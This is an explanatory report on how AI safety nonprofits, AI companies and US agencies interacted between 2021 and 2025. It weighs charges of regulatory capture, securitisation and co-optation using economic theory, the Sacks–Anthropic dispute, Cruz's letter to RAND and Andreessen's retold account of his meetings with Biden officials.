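# AI safety advocates and the US government, 2021–2025: capture, state control and independence

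## Background: the organisations, the agencies and what capture means

AI safety aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as its use in building weapons or the loss of human control over it. Between 2021 and 2025, a small set of American nonprofits, think tanks and campaign groups brought this concern into the executive branch of the US government. Some of their people took federal posts, while others lobbied officials, briefed them or drafted rules for them. Observers still disagree about whether this work benefited the public, the large AI companies, the security agencies or almost no one.

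AI safety grew out of philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that might threaten human existence, and says it was heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Researchers then turned these fears into technical problems, such as how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which criticises the field for neglecting anti-Black racism, borrows a description of it as a community with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funders. Because of this overlap, arguments about the field's influence tend to turn to its funding.

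### The organisations

In this dispute, an AI safety organisation is a nonprofit, think tank or campaign group whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Two of the most influential bodies involved do not quite fit that definition, but critics include them because of who funds them and who has worked there.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. It says it was founded in early 2019 to supply policymakers with analysis of new technologies and their effect on security. CSET's main funder has since raised its total support above $100 million. Founders Pledge's profile for donors, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, adds that CSET also aims to train young researchers who will go on to make policy.

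The other is the RAND Corporation, which began in the 1940s as a research project for the air force and has advised the government, largely on defence, ever since. When reporters wrote in late 2023 about RAND's ties to effective altruism, Sella Nevo, who runs a research centre there, told VentureBeat that giving research to policymakers "is literally what we do."

The Horizon Institute for Public Service provides staff more than research. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it trains specialists in AI and biosecurity and places them in the federal government or in think tanks. These placements bring expertise to congressional offices and agencies short of technical staff, and help the specialists start careers in Washington.

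The campaigning groups are smaller and mostly newer. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that it had registered its first federal lobbyist by that October. The Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation, drafted a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a federal permit. Americans for Responsible Innovation started with Eric Gastfriend, a telehealth entrepreneur who had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard. Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was paying for the project himself, and the group promised in a job advertisement to become "one of the major players influencing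 AI policy." PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds street protests and wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful models.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded many of these groups and was the largest funder of AI safety work in the period. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET its first grant and also funded RAND and the Center for AI Safety. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

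OpenAI and Anthropic matter throughout this report. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose. Both companies sell frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, so both have a commercial stake in any rule about such models. Their requests to government can closely resemble those of the nonprofits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that both companies urged federal agencies to build the capacity to assess powerful AI systems quickly, and to share classified intelligence about threats.

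### The government, and a timeline

The White House sets the direction of policy. A president can sign an executive order, which tells agencies how to use powers they already hold and which a successor can cancel. President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, required developers to share safety test results. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this requirement as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. Congress passed no general law on frontier models from 2021 to 2025.

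The National Security Council is the president's forum for defence and foreign policy. Its staff, who work for the White House, coordinate the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, and much of their work is secret. The Commerce Department controls exports, including those of the chips that AI companies need, and it contains NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It does not license products or fine companies, and neither did the AI Safety Institute, the model-testing body that Commerce created inside NIST.

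The main dates are these:

- January 2021: Joe Biden becomes president.
- October 2022: Commerce restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and AI soon becomes a leading subject in Congress.
- July 2023: seven companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, make voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the AI order. Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute within days.
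- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let the institute test new models before release.
- October 2024: Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI.
- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and rescinds the AI order the same day.
- 2025–26: Commerce renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while Horizon carries on; a notice from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invited students to apply for its 2027 class.

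### What capture means

People who complain that someone has "captured" AI policy are borrowing a term from economics. The usual starting point is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the rules work mainly for its benefit, whereas most people had supposed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public.

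Stigler reasoned that an industry has much to gain from the state's power to tax people and forbid things, which no private firm has. A subsidy attracts newcomers who then share the money, while a barrier to entry keeps them out, so he predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such a barrier. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines at the time, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A licence for frontier models would also be a barrier to entry, which is why people raise the issue of capture as soon as anyone proposes one.

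Stigler also tested the idea with data on truck weight limits, which every state had in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks competed with them less) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation among the states. The pattern fits a contest between farmers and railways, but the finding about roads also fits a regulator who only wanted to prevent damage to highways. Much of the later work on capture is ambiguous in the same way.

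Two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that Stigler's followers made the diagnosis far too easily. Nearly every rule helps somebody, so a search for winners will always turn some up. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms definite enough that evidence or argument could prove the account wrong;
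- that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest;
- that the group acted with the intent of producing this move, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture an agency, or benefited from its decisions, does not meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new railway commission, because the commission would in time adopt the railways' point of view. The letter proves only that one interested lawyer expected capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that capture happened. Some doubt remains about how far the airlines' own efforts produced the Civil Aeronautics Board's policy, even though Carpenter and Moss regard the board as probably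 the best American case of capture.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a special interest has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. So a critic who showed that a company had changed part of an AI rule in its own favour would still have to argue separately for scrapping the rule.

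All three parts of the test are hard to meet for AI. For example, Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be read from the statutes Congress has passed, but no such statute existed for frontier models. Experts do not agree on a substitute. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) and identified 14 different goals for regulation. Only one, preventing harm, came up in most of the interviews.

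How far policy has moved depends on where one starts measuring. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese gives the example of an industry that persuades a regulator to reduce the costs it imposes from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion. The industry has gained from lobbying but is still worse off than it would be with no regulation. Showing that lobbying caused a change in policy is harder still, because one would have to know what officials would have done without it. Coglianese adds that people on the left tend to see capture in weak laws and people on the right in strict ones, and both sides do this with AI.

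### Industry, cause and state

Capture by industry can lead to more regulation or less. Stigler described rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most of the recent alarm has been about this. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024, a few months after the Biden AI order, mostly feared weak rules or none. Most of them also did not believe that anyone had yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small, and Wei held a fellowship at RAND, one of the bodies under suspicion, though none of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

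Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They read 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of 27 mechanisms that enable capture, from lobbying to contentious readings of copyright law, and they regard governments as willing partners. The count shows how varied the tactics are but not how often they worked, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, it is evidence of action but not of a shift in policy.

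Capture can happen without bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that officials who know they understand little turn to those who understand more, often the dominant technology companies. In AI safety, the other main pool of expertise was the effective altruism community. Nevo told VentureBeat that anyone who had worked in the area for long had quite likely dealt with that community in some way. If so, a shared background between an official and an advocate is weak evidence of capture.

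In capture by a cause, activists rather than the industry sway the regulator. Carpenter and Moss allow for this in a footnote, where they say that activists may value safety, for example, more than the public does, and may push regulation further than the public would want. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the worry to teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose livelihoods AI threatens, any of whom might try to sway an AI regulator. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares safety advocates to the Baptists in an older story about bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their Sunday sales, and politicians could please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral arguments.

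Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is hard to apply to campaigners because it requires an industry to knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. A company may well know that it is doing this, but a sincere campaigner hardly ever does, because they believe their cause is in the public interest. On a strict reading, almost no sincere campaigner would meet the definition, however much harm their policy did. The footnote on activists makes more sense on a looser reading, under which it is enough that the group meant to change the policy and that the change in fact went against the public interest.

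In co-optation the influence runs the other way, as an institution absorbs its critics and they come to serve its aims instead of their own. Stigler allowed for this too, remarking that a group may be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes." The institution may give its critics seats and titles, or it may only adopt their vocabulary. In either case, the main evidence comes from comparing what the critics asked for before they had access with what they ask for now. Access here means regular contact with officials, government posts or a look at unreleased models, and whoever grants it can take it away.

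### One meeting

Suppose Congress creates an Office of Model Licensing, which can block the release of an AI model. (No such office exists.) In March its deputy director meets for an hour with an advocate from a safety nonprofit. The advocate leaves a two-page proposal to bar companies from releasing a large model without an outside audit costing $5 million. In June the office adopts the rule almost word for word.

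Investigators then learn that a big AI company paid for the proposal, and that its lawyers chose the $5 million figure because three smaller rivals could not afford it. The meeting is now evidence for capture by industry, because the advocate was conveying the company's message, perhaps without knowing it.

The example would look like capture by a cause if the facts were different. In this version, no company paid, and the big developers fought the audit. The nonprofit's members simply fear catastrophe more than most voters do. A study by the office found that the audit would do the public more harm by delaying medicines than it would prevent by reducing accidents, and the advocate used her hour to persuade the deputy director to shelve the study.

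In another version of this scenario, the deputy director asks for the meeting. The office wants to hold new models back so that the armed forces can have them first, and it needs a respectable reason. It adopts the audit, gives the advocate a seat on an advisory board and cites her when it refuses a release. A year later, her group, which used to campaign against military AI, has stopped mentioning the subject, and it is reasonable to suspect co-optation.

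A more ordinary possibility is that the office settled on the audit in January, before it had heard of her. Or the audit may have been a good idea, and she brought it to the office as any citizen should. The visitor log would show the same entry in every case, so telling them apart would require the early drafts, the funder's letters, the shelved study and the group's statements from before and after.

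### Four views of the period

Some critics argue that safety advocates, whether as allies or as dupes, helped the federal government and the large AI companies take control of AI. Others argue that the national security agencies took over the cause and turned it towards secrecy and rivalry with China. Scholars would call this securitisation, which means treating a subject as a national security matter, so that decisions about it move to security agencies. A third group says that officials listened to the warnings and then largely ignored them. Advocates also disagree about method. Some think they do the most good by working inside government, while others think that only people outside it stay free to object.

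These views differ on four questions of fact. The simplest is who joined the Biden administration from the safety world, and who paid them. If the movement's members held the relevant posts, it is hard to say that government ignored it, unless those posts had no influence. The second is what the Biden AI order did, compared with what safety groups and companies had each asked for. The third is whether funding and access change what advocates are willing to say in public. If they don't, the charge of co-optation is weak. The fourth is whether state control of AI, meaning government power to decide who may build, release or use a system, grew after January 2025, when the advocates had fallen out of favour. If it did, officials needed the advocates' arguments less than the critics suppose.

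## The charge that safety advocates helped government and large companies control AI

Some critics believe that AI safety advocates, intentionally or not, helped two much more powerful groups. In their view, the advocates helped large AI companies by raising the prospect of rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, and helped federal officials by giving them a reason to supervise a technology that private firms had built. Start-up investors have made the complaint about companies most forcefully. Republican politicians have more often started with the complaint about government, although by 2024 many critics were making both.

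### Bootleggers and Baptists

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and now co-leads the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress in favour of regulation, Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which applied the story of the Baptists and bootleggers to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could end humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and by open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. Andreessen argued that the Baptists supply the moral case for regulation but are naive about politics, and that the more politically astute bootleggers win.

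Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", Congress passed the act in their name, and the same banks are now much larger. Banks grow for many reasons, and Andreessen does not try to separate them. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*, expected experts to quibble with the details but added that many shared Andreessen's general view of the law.

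The argument holds even if AI is as dangerous as the Baptists fear. Andreessen thinks they are wrong and calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, but he also says that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. Someone who worries about extinction could accept that warning and ask for rules that are harder to exploit.

His argument is weaker when he adds that some of the apparent Baptists are also bootleggers because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them. Payment is a good reason to check what someone says, but it does not make the claim false. The critic Alan Jacobs notes that one of the linked examples in Andreessen's essay of people paid to attack AI is a Stanford project whose researchers reported many benefits as well as concerns. Andreessen would also be a bootlegger by his own standard, because his firm has invested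 in several AI developers and he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing its own models openly.

Conditions in Washington after the release of ChatGPT give the critics better support. According to a Pirate Wires article quoted in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, effective altruists led or funded almost all the groups then working on AI policy, and legislators turned to these groups because "they were the only ones who showed up." *Law Proofing the Future* gives general reasons why capture is more likely at such a moment: the technology is changing fast, companies know far more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

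The same newsletter describes this influence fading. In autumn 2023 the Senate began a series of Insight Forums, which brought in more than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and elsewhere, and discussion in Washington became calmer. By the middle of 2024, many lawmakers had become more optimistic about AI. Influence has to last to count as capture, and by these critics' own account the advocates had no rivals for influence in Washington for only about a year.

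### How a safety rule can keep competitors out

In an interview on his firm's podcast, reported by Confino, Andreessen said that big companies want a market in which "you need to have fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people." Such a market would favor them because much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one.

Suppose a law requires every developer of a large model to test it, document the tests and answer officials' questions, and that this takes $10 million a year in lawyers and staff. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend a tenth of one per cent of it on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. If each company keeps 20 cents of every dollar after its other costs, it needs $50 million in revenue before it has paid for compliance at all. (In general, the break-even revenue is the fixed cost divided by the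 profit margin.)

A new company has no revenue, so its investors would have to pay. Some will decide not to, so many of the rivals the law keeps out are never founded and can't be counted. The big company also pays its $10 million, but it still gains if those rivals would have cost it more than that in lost customers and lower prices. In that case, it has a reason to ask for the law.

Open-source developers would be even worse off. Someone who gives a model away has no sales to cover the cost, and cannot recall the copies once other people have them. If the law also requires a permit, the developer faces delay and an official's judgement, and a company that employs former officials can handle both more easily. Andreessen said on the podcast that the lobbying was meant to protect big companies from open source as well as from start-ups. His firm's spokesperson declined to tell Confino which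 big companies Andreessen had in mind.

How much the fixed costs of compliance hurt small developers depends on how a rule is drafted. Exempting small developers removes the cost where it does the most harm, although a growing company will still face it at the threshold and might stay small to avoid it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. At the frontier, the price of computing already excludes nearly everyone, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford $10 million for compliance. So the argument from fixed costs is fairly weak against rules that apply only at the frontier, but strong against rules that reach well below it. The argument is stronger against permits, because a delay of some months can put a young company out of business even if it could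 have afforded the paperwork.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was replying on X to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quoted him as holding Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to write law for the whole country, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

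Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025), he objected to "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions and stressed that it had often agreed with the administration, for instance by praising executive orders on AI competitiveness. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups, which are among its main customers, and that SB 53 spared smaller developers.

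Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took Sacks to mean that safety talk was merely a commercial tactic, and called this a convenient line for people who want AI to move faster. Nolan notes that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, which makes the commercial reading harder to believe. If the law had protected large developers in general, the others should have wanted it too. They may have misjudged their interests or hoped for no law at all, and Anthropic may have expected a reputation for caution to win customers, but one would still expect a cartel to produce more than one supporter.

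Sacks later changed the charge. On the All-In podcast of 27 March 2026, after he had left the adviser's post, he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models." He allowed that the company's motive might be ideological, but said, "Regardless, I do think it is a form of regulatory capture," because permits help big companies and create "moats" that newcomers cannot cross. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, reported the remarks with approval.

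This version is more plausible because assessing it doesn't require knowing Amodei's motives. But it drops the intent that Carpenter and Moss require, leaving only a prediction about the effects of permits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also holds that capture "need not be a corrupt" process, which is true, but an honest process can still be deliberate. The charge also fits chip permits poorly, because they limit whom chip makers may sell to abroad. Any benefit to Anthropic would come mostly from slowing its foreign competitors, especially those in China, and much less from keeping American start-ups out.

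Sacks and Amodei argued again in August 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models. Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he blamed the cost of computing. Sacks answered that any agency for AI would become a "DMV for AI" (the DMV issues driving licences in the US), with long queues of models waiting for approval. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to hand out widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize."

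Kahn sided with Amodei. He granted that big restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The example is a fair answer to the claim that all regulation ends in monopoly, but it answers Sacks's worry about permits less well, because restaurants do not have to submit each new dish for federal testing.

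The critics also have influence. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm, which manages $90 billion, as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides, and as an opponent of most regulation. If that influence ever amounted to capture, it would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

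### How companies influence policy, according to 17 experts

Wei and colleagues' interview study from early 2024 is one of the few attempts to examine company influence systematically. They asked 17 experts which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to shape US policy, and how the companies did so. They then sorted the answers into channels of influence and counted the interviews in which each came up.

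Agenda-setting, or influencing which subjects policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, which includes lobbying, in 13. Ten experts described companies shaping academic research, for example by funding it, and nine described companies managing the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned status, meaning that officials defer to people they admire.

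These answers partly support Andreessen. A company that sets the agenda can get officials talking about distant catastrophes instead of copyright or discrimination, and the experts did worry about regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others. But the bootleggers in his argument want strict rules, and the experts mostly feared weak ones. The interviews also record what informed people believed when the Biden AI order was still new, and their belief that a company was trying to set the agenda does not prove that it succeeded. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government and more independent funding for AI research, so that officials would depend less on companies for facts and advice.

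### Cruz's letter to RAND

Senator Ted Cruz connected AI safety to free speech in a letter to Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee that oversees science and technology, called AI regulation "a new opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech" and said that the Biden AI order would also "protect powerful and established AI companies."

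Cruz's argument depends on how broadly "safety" is defined. At an international summit in Britain in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI risks to include threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole, and named misinformation among the greatest threats to democracy. If safety includes misinformation, officials who write safety standards can influence what a model will tell people. Cruz believed that the administration had already pressed social media companies to remove posts, and that with AI it could go further and "determine, at the technology's outset, what content Americans can see and share."

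Cruz chose RAND because it had helped draft the order and because he saw links between RAND and both the AI companies and the regulation of online speech. He noted that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member until November 2023, also worked for RAND, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the year before. He also cited RAND's contracts to study misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security, and an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested the government might set basic requirements for content moderation. He asked Matheny to name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order and to list its federal grants and contracts on misinformation or AI since January 2021.

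Parts of this case are inaccurate or unsupported. Matheny had left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He opened with a phrase about a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", which comes from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case in which the majority ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. RAND had studied misinformation for a government department, but Cruz gave no instance of it asking a company to remove anything.

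The point about breadth is stronger. The order directed NIST to develop the standards, and NIST cannot compel companies to follow them, but a later Congress or president could make such standards a condition of release. Safety organisations mostly worried about weapons and loss of control, and did not need a definition as broad as Harris's. But they could not choose who would use a power once it existed, and a senator who distrusted the administration had reason to ask what else officials might count as unsafe.

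### Fear of catastrophe as a reason for unlimited government

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, takes the worry about government much further. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that the usual political answer to every existential risk is world government, and that an Antichrist would come to power today by talking constantly about Armageddon and the need to regulate. Thiel does not deny that technology is dangerous, but he thinks a totalitarian world state is also an existential risk, and that people who fear the other risks tend not to count it.

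By this reasoning, almost any measure that prevents a disaster that would kill everyone seems justified. If a small group anywhere could cause the disaster, the authorities have to watch small groups everywhere. The authority must also be global, because a country that refused to take part would leave a gap. This reasoning sets no limit on surveillance, because more of it always reduces the risk further.

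To support this charge, critics cite Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone else opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives.

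Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, policing effective enough to stop crimes before they happen, and effective global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which computers and human officers monitor. In context, the passage describes what full protection would take, and Bostrom warns that such a system could itself produce tyranny, though critics quote the passage as a confession. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he says its possible truth is a considerable reason to want surveillance and global governance, so critics have some basis for connecting his argument to both.

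Whether the argument applies to AI depends on how many people can build dangerous systems. Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, so a government could supervise them by watching a few companies and leave everyone else alone. The federal permits that the Center for AI Policy proposed would have worked this way. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, so a rule that aims to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to cover more people each year. Thiel's question about where it stops then becomes hard to answer. Advocates can avoid this problem by accepting that some abilities will spread and preparing society for them, but that means giving up on complete protection.

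Thiel's own position is awkward, as Douthat suggested to him in the interview, because Palantir sells the kind of software a surveillance state would want. *From the New World* makes a more modest version of the same complaint, defining AI safety as a "fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI." On this view, people who wanted control for ordinary reasons only needed allies with an alarming argument, and nobody had to plan a world government.

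### What Biden officials told Andreessen

The most dramatic evidence for such an alliance is Andreessen's account of a visit he and Horowitz made to Washington in May 2024. He has said that senior Biden officials told them the government would confine AI to two or three companies under its control. He has described the visit several times, and his descriptions differ.

The earliest version dates from July 2024, when the two partners explained on their own podcast why they were supporting Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile commentary, quotes it at length. The officials they had met included Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Andreessen told the story to the podcaster Joe Rogan in late November, and Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration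 Wanted To Control AI* is a clip of that telling. He told it again in December to Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reprinted the central passage when Sacks endorsed it, and added his remark that Biden's AI staff had since gone to Anthropic. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* excerpts a fourth version, from a January 2025 interview with Douthat.

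| Telling | What officials said or thought | How he or Horowitz puts it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, own podcast | Start-ups will not be important, and few companies can field big models | Horowitz sums up what the White House believes | Techdirt |
| November 2024, Rogan | The government will control "a small number of large companies"; do not start start-ups | Part summary, part reported speech | Grabien |
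| December 2024, Weiss | "two or three big companies" in a "government cocoon"; start-ups will not be "allowed to exist" | Reported speech, with the aside "I'm paraphrasing" | MRC Free Speech America |
| January 2025, Douthat | "two or three large companies"; "There will be no start-ups" | Direct speech, with no such warning | Mind Matters |

The story becomes more definite as it is retold. In July, Horowitz described a forecast about the market, which he thought was mistaken because officials did not understand how cheaply a small model can learn from a large one. By January, the forecast had become an announcement of policy. Andreessen's aside about paraphrasing, which he made to Weiss as he reached the "cocoon", does not appear in the Douthat interview or in MRC Free Speech America's reprint. In the last two versions, Andreessen says he asked how anyone could ban mathematics, and an official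 answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

None of this shows that Andreessen made the story up. People often sharpen a story when they retell it, and in July the partners may have felt less free to repeat a private conversation. But even Power Line (2024), a sympathetic conservative blog, found it "not at all clear" after the Rogan interview whether an official had laid out such a plan, and thought it improbable. Andreessen was also not a neutral source. He had published his essay on bootleggers a year before the meetings, and The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* records donations of at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. It also discloses that he was a small early investor in The Free Press. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the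 Biden administration* (2024) adds that his firm's AI investments included xAI and Mistral AI, which would have suffered under the policy he described.

Weiss asked Altman about the claim later that month. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he replied, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said OpenAI had been in a room with the administration and other companies, but nobody had ever proposed that only a few firms could build AI and would then have to obey. Altman had an obvious reason to deny the claim, because OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. But he had little reason to protect the outgoing officials, and in the same answer he doubted that they were competent enough for such a scheme. The main limit on his denial is that he was describing his own meetings and could not know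 what someone told Andreessen.

Sullivan could know at least part of it. Days before leaving office, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) about a conversation with Andreessen that had "a very different tone." He recalled Andreessen urging him to consider both the dangers and the advantage of having the world run its AI applications on American technology, which Sullivan thought was "a very fair point." Axios does not date the conversation, so he may have been describing another occasion. In the same interview, Sullivan said that AI would require "a new model of relationship" between government and the companies, possibly one more ambitious than regulation and support. An investor who already feared a cartel might well have understood this as a plan to create one.

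The administration's published policy was the opposite. In January 2024 White House staff and the antitrust agencies held a listening session on competition in AI, and the White House (2024) promised afterwards to apply competition law to new industries as they developed. On 30 July 2024, about two months after Andreessen's visit, the Commerce Department published a report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Fortune (2024) reported that the department saw no need at that time to restrict them. "We recognize the importance of open systems," said Alan Davidson, the official in charge. This position is hard to reconcile with officials' having just said that the days of releasing code on the internet were over.

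It does not quite refute Andreessen, because he says the officials were also talking about a second Biden term, which never came. The Commerce Department advised the government to keep monitoring open models and be ready to act, so later restrictions remained possible. It is reasonably certain that the partners met senior officials, came away alarmed, and endorsed Trump that summer. Without notes from the meetings, or testimony from whoever made the remarks, nobody who wasn't there can tell whether an official announced a plan, guessed where the market was heading, or said something careless. A guess seems most likely, because it matches the earliest account and doesn't imply that the Commerce Department contradicted the White House within weeks.

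Safety organisations are also absent from the story. In the Douthat interview, Andreessen says the officials' motive was preventing "hate speech or misinformation", which is Cruz's concern, and does not mention extinction. Even if his account is entirely accurate, it shows only what some officials wanted. Connecting it to the safety movement would take separate evidence that advocates had given them the idea.

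## The charge that the national security state took over the safety cause

Critics on the left think Andreessen and Cruz have the relationship backwards. They say defence and intelligence officials used the safety advocates, taking up the warnings that suited them and ignoring the rest. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons was especially useful, they argue, because it gave officials a reason to bring AI into the armed forces quickly and to keep it from China.

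### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the most technical version of the charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of helping the military abandon safety standards that go back to the Cold War.

Those standards owe much to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and the public, through its representatives, should decide how much of that risk to accept. This limit is the risk threshold. For nuclear power, Starr suggested that nobody should face a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000, about the risk people accept in everyday life. His design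 target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards.

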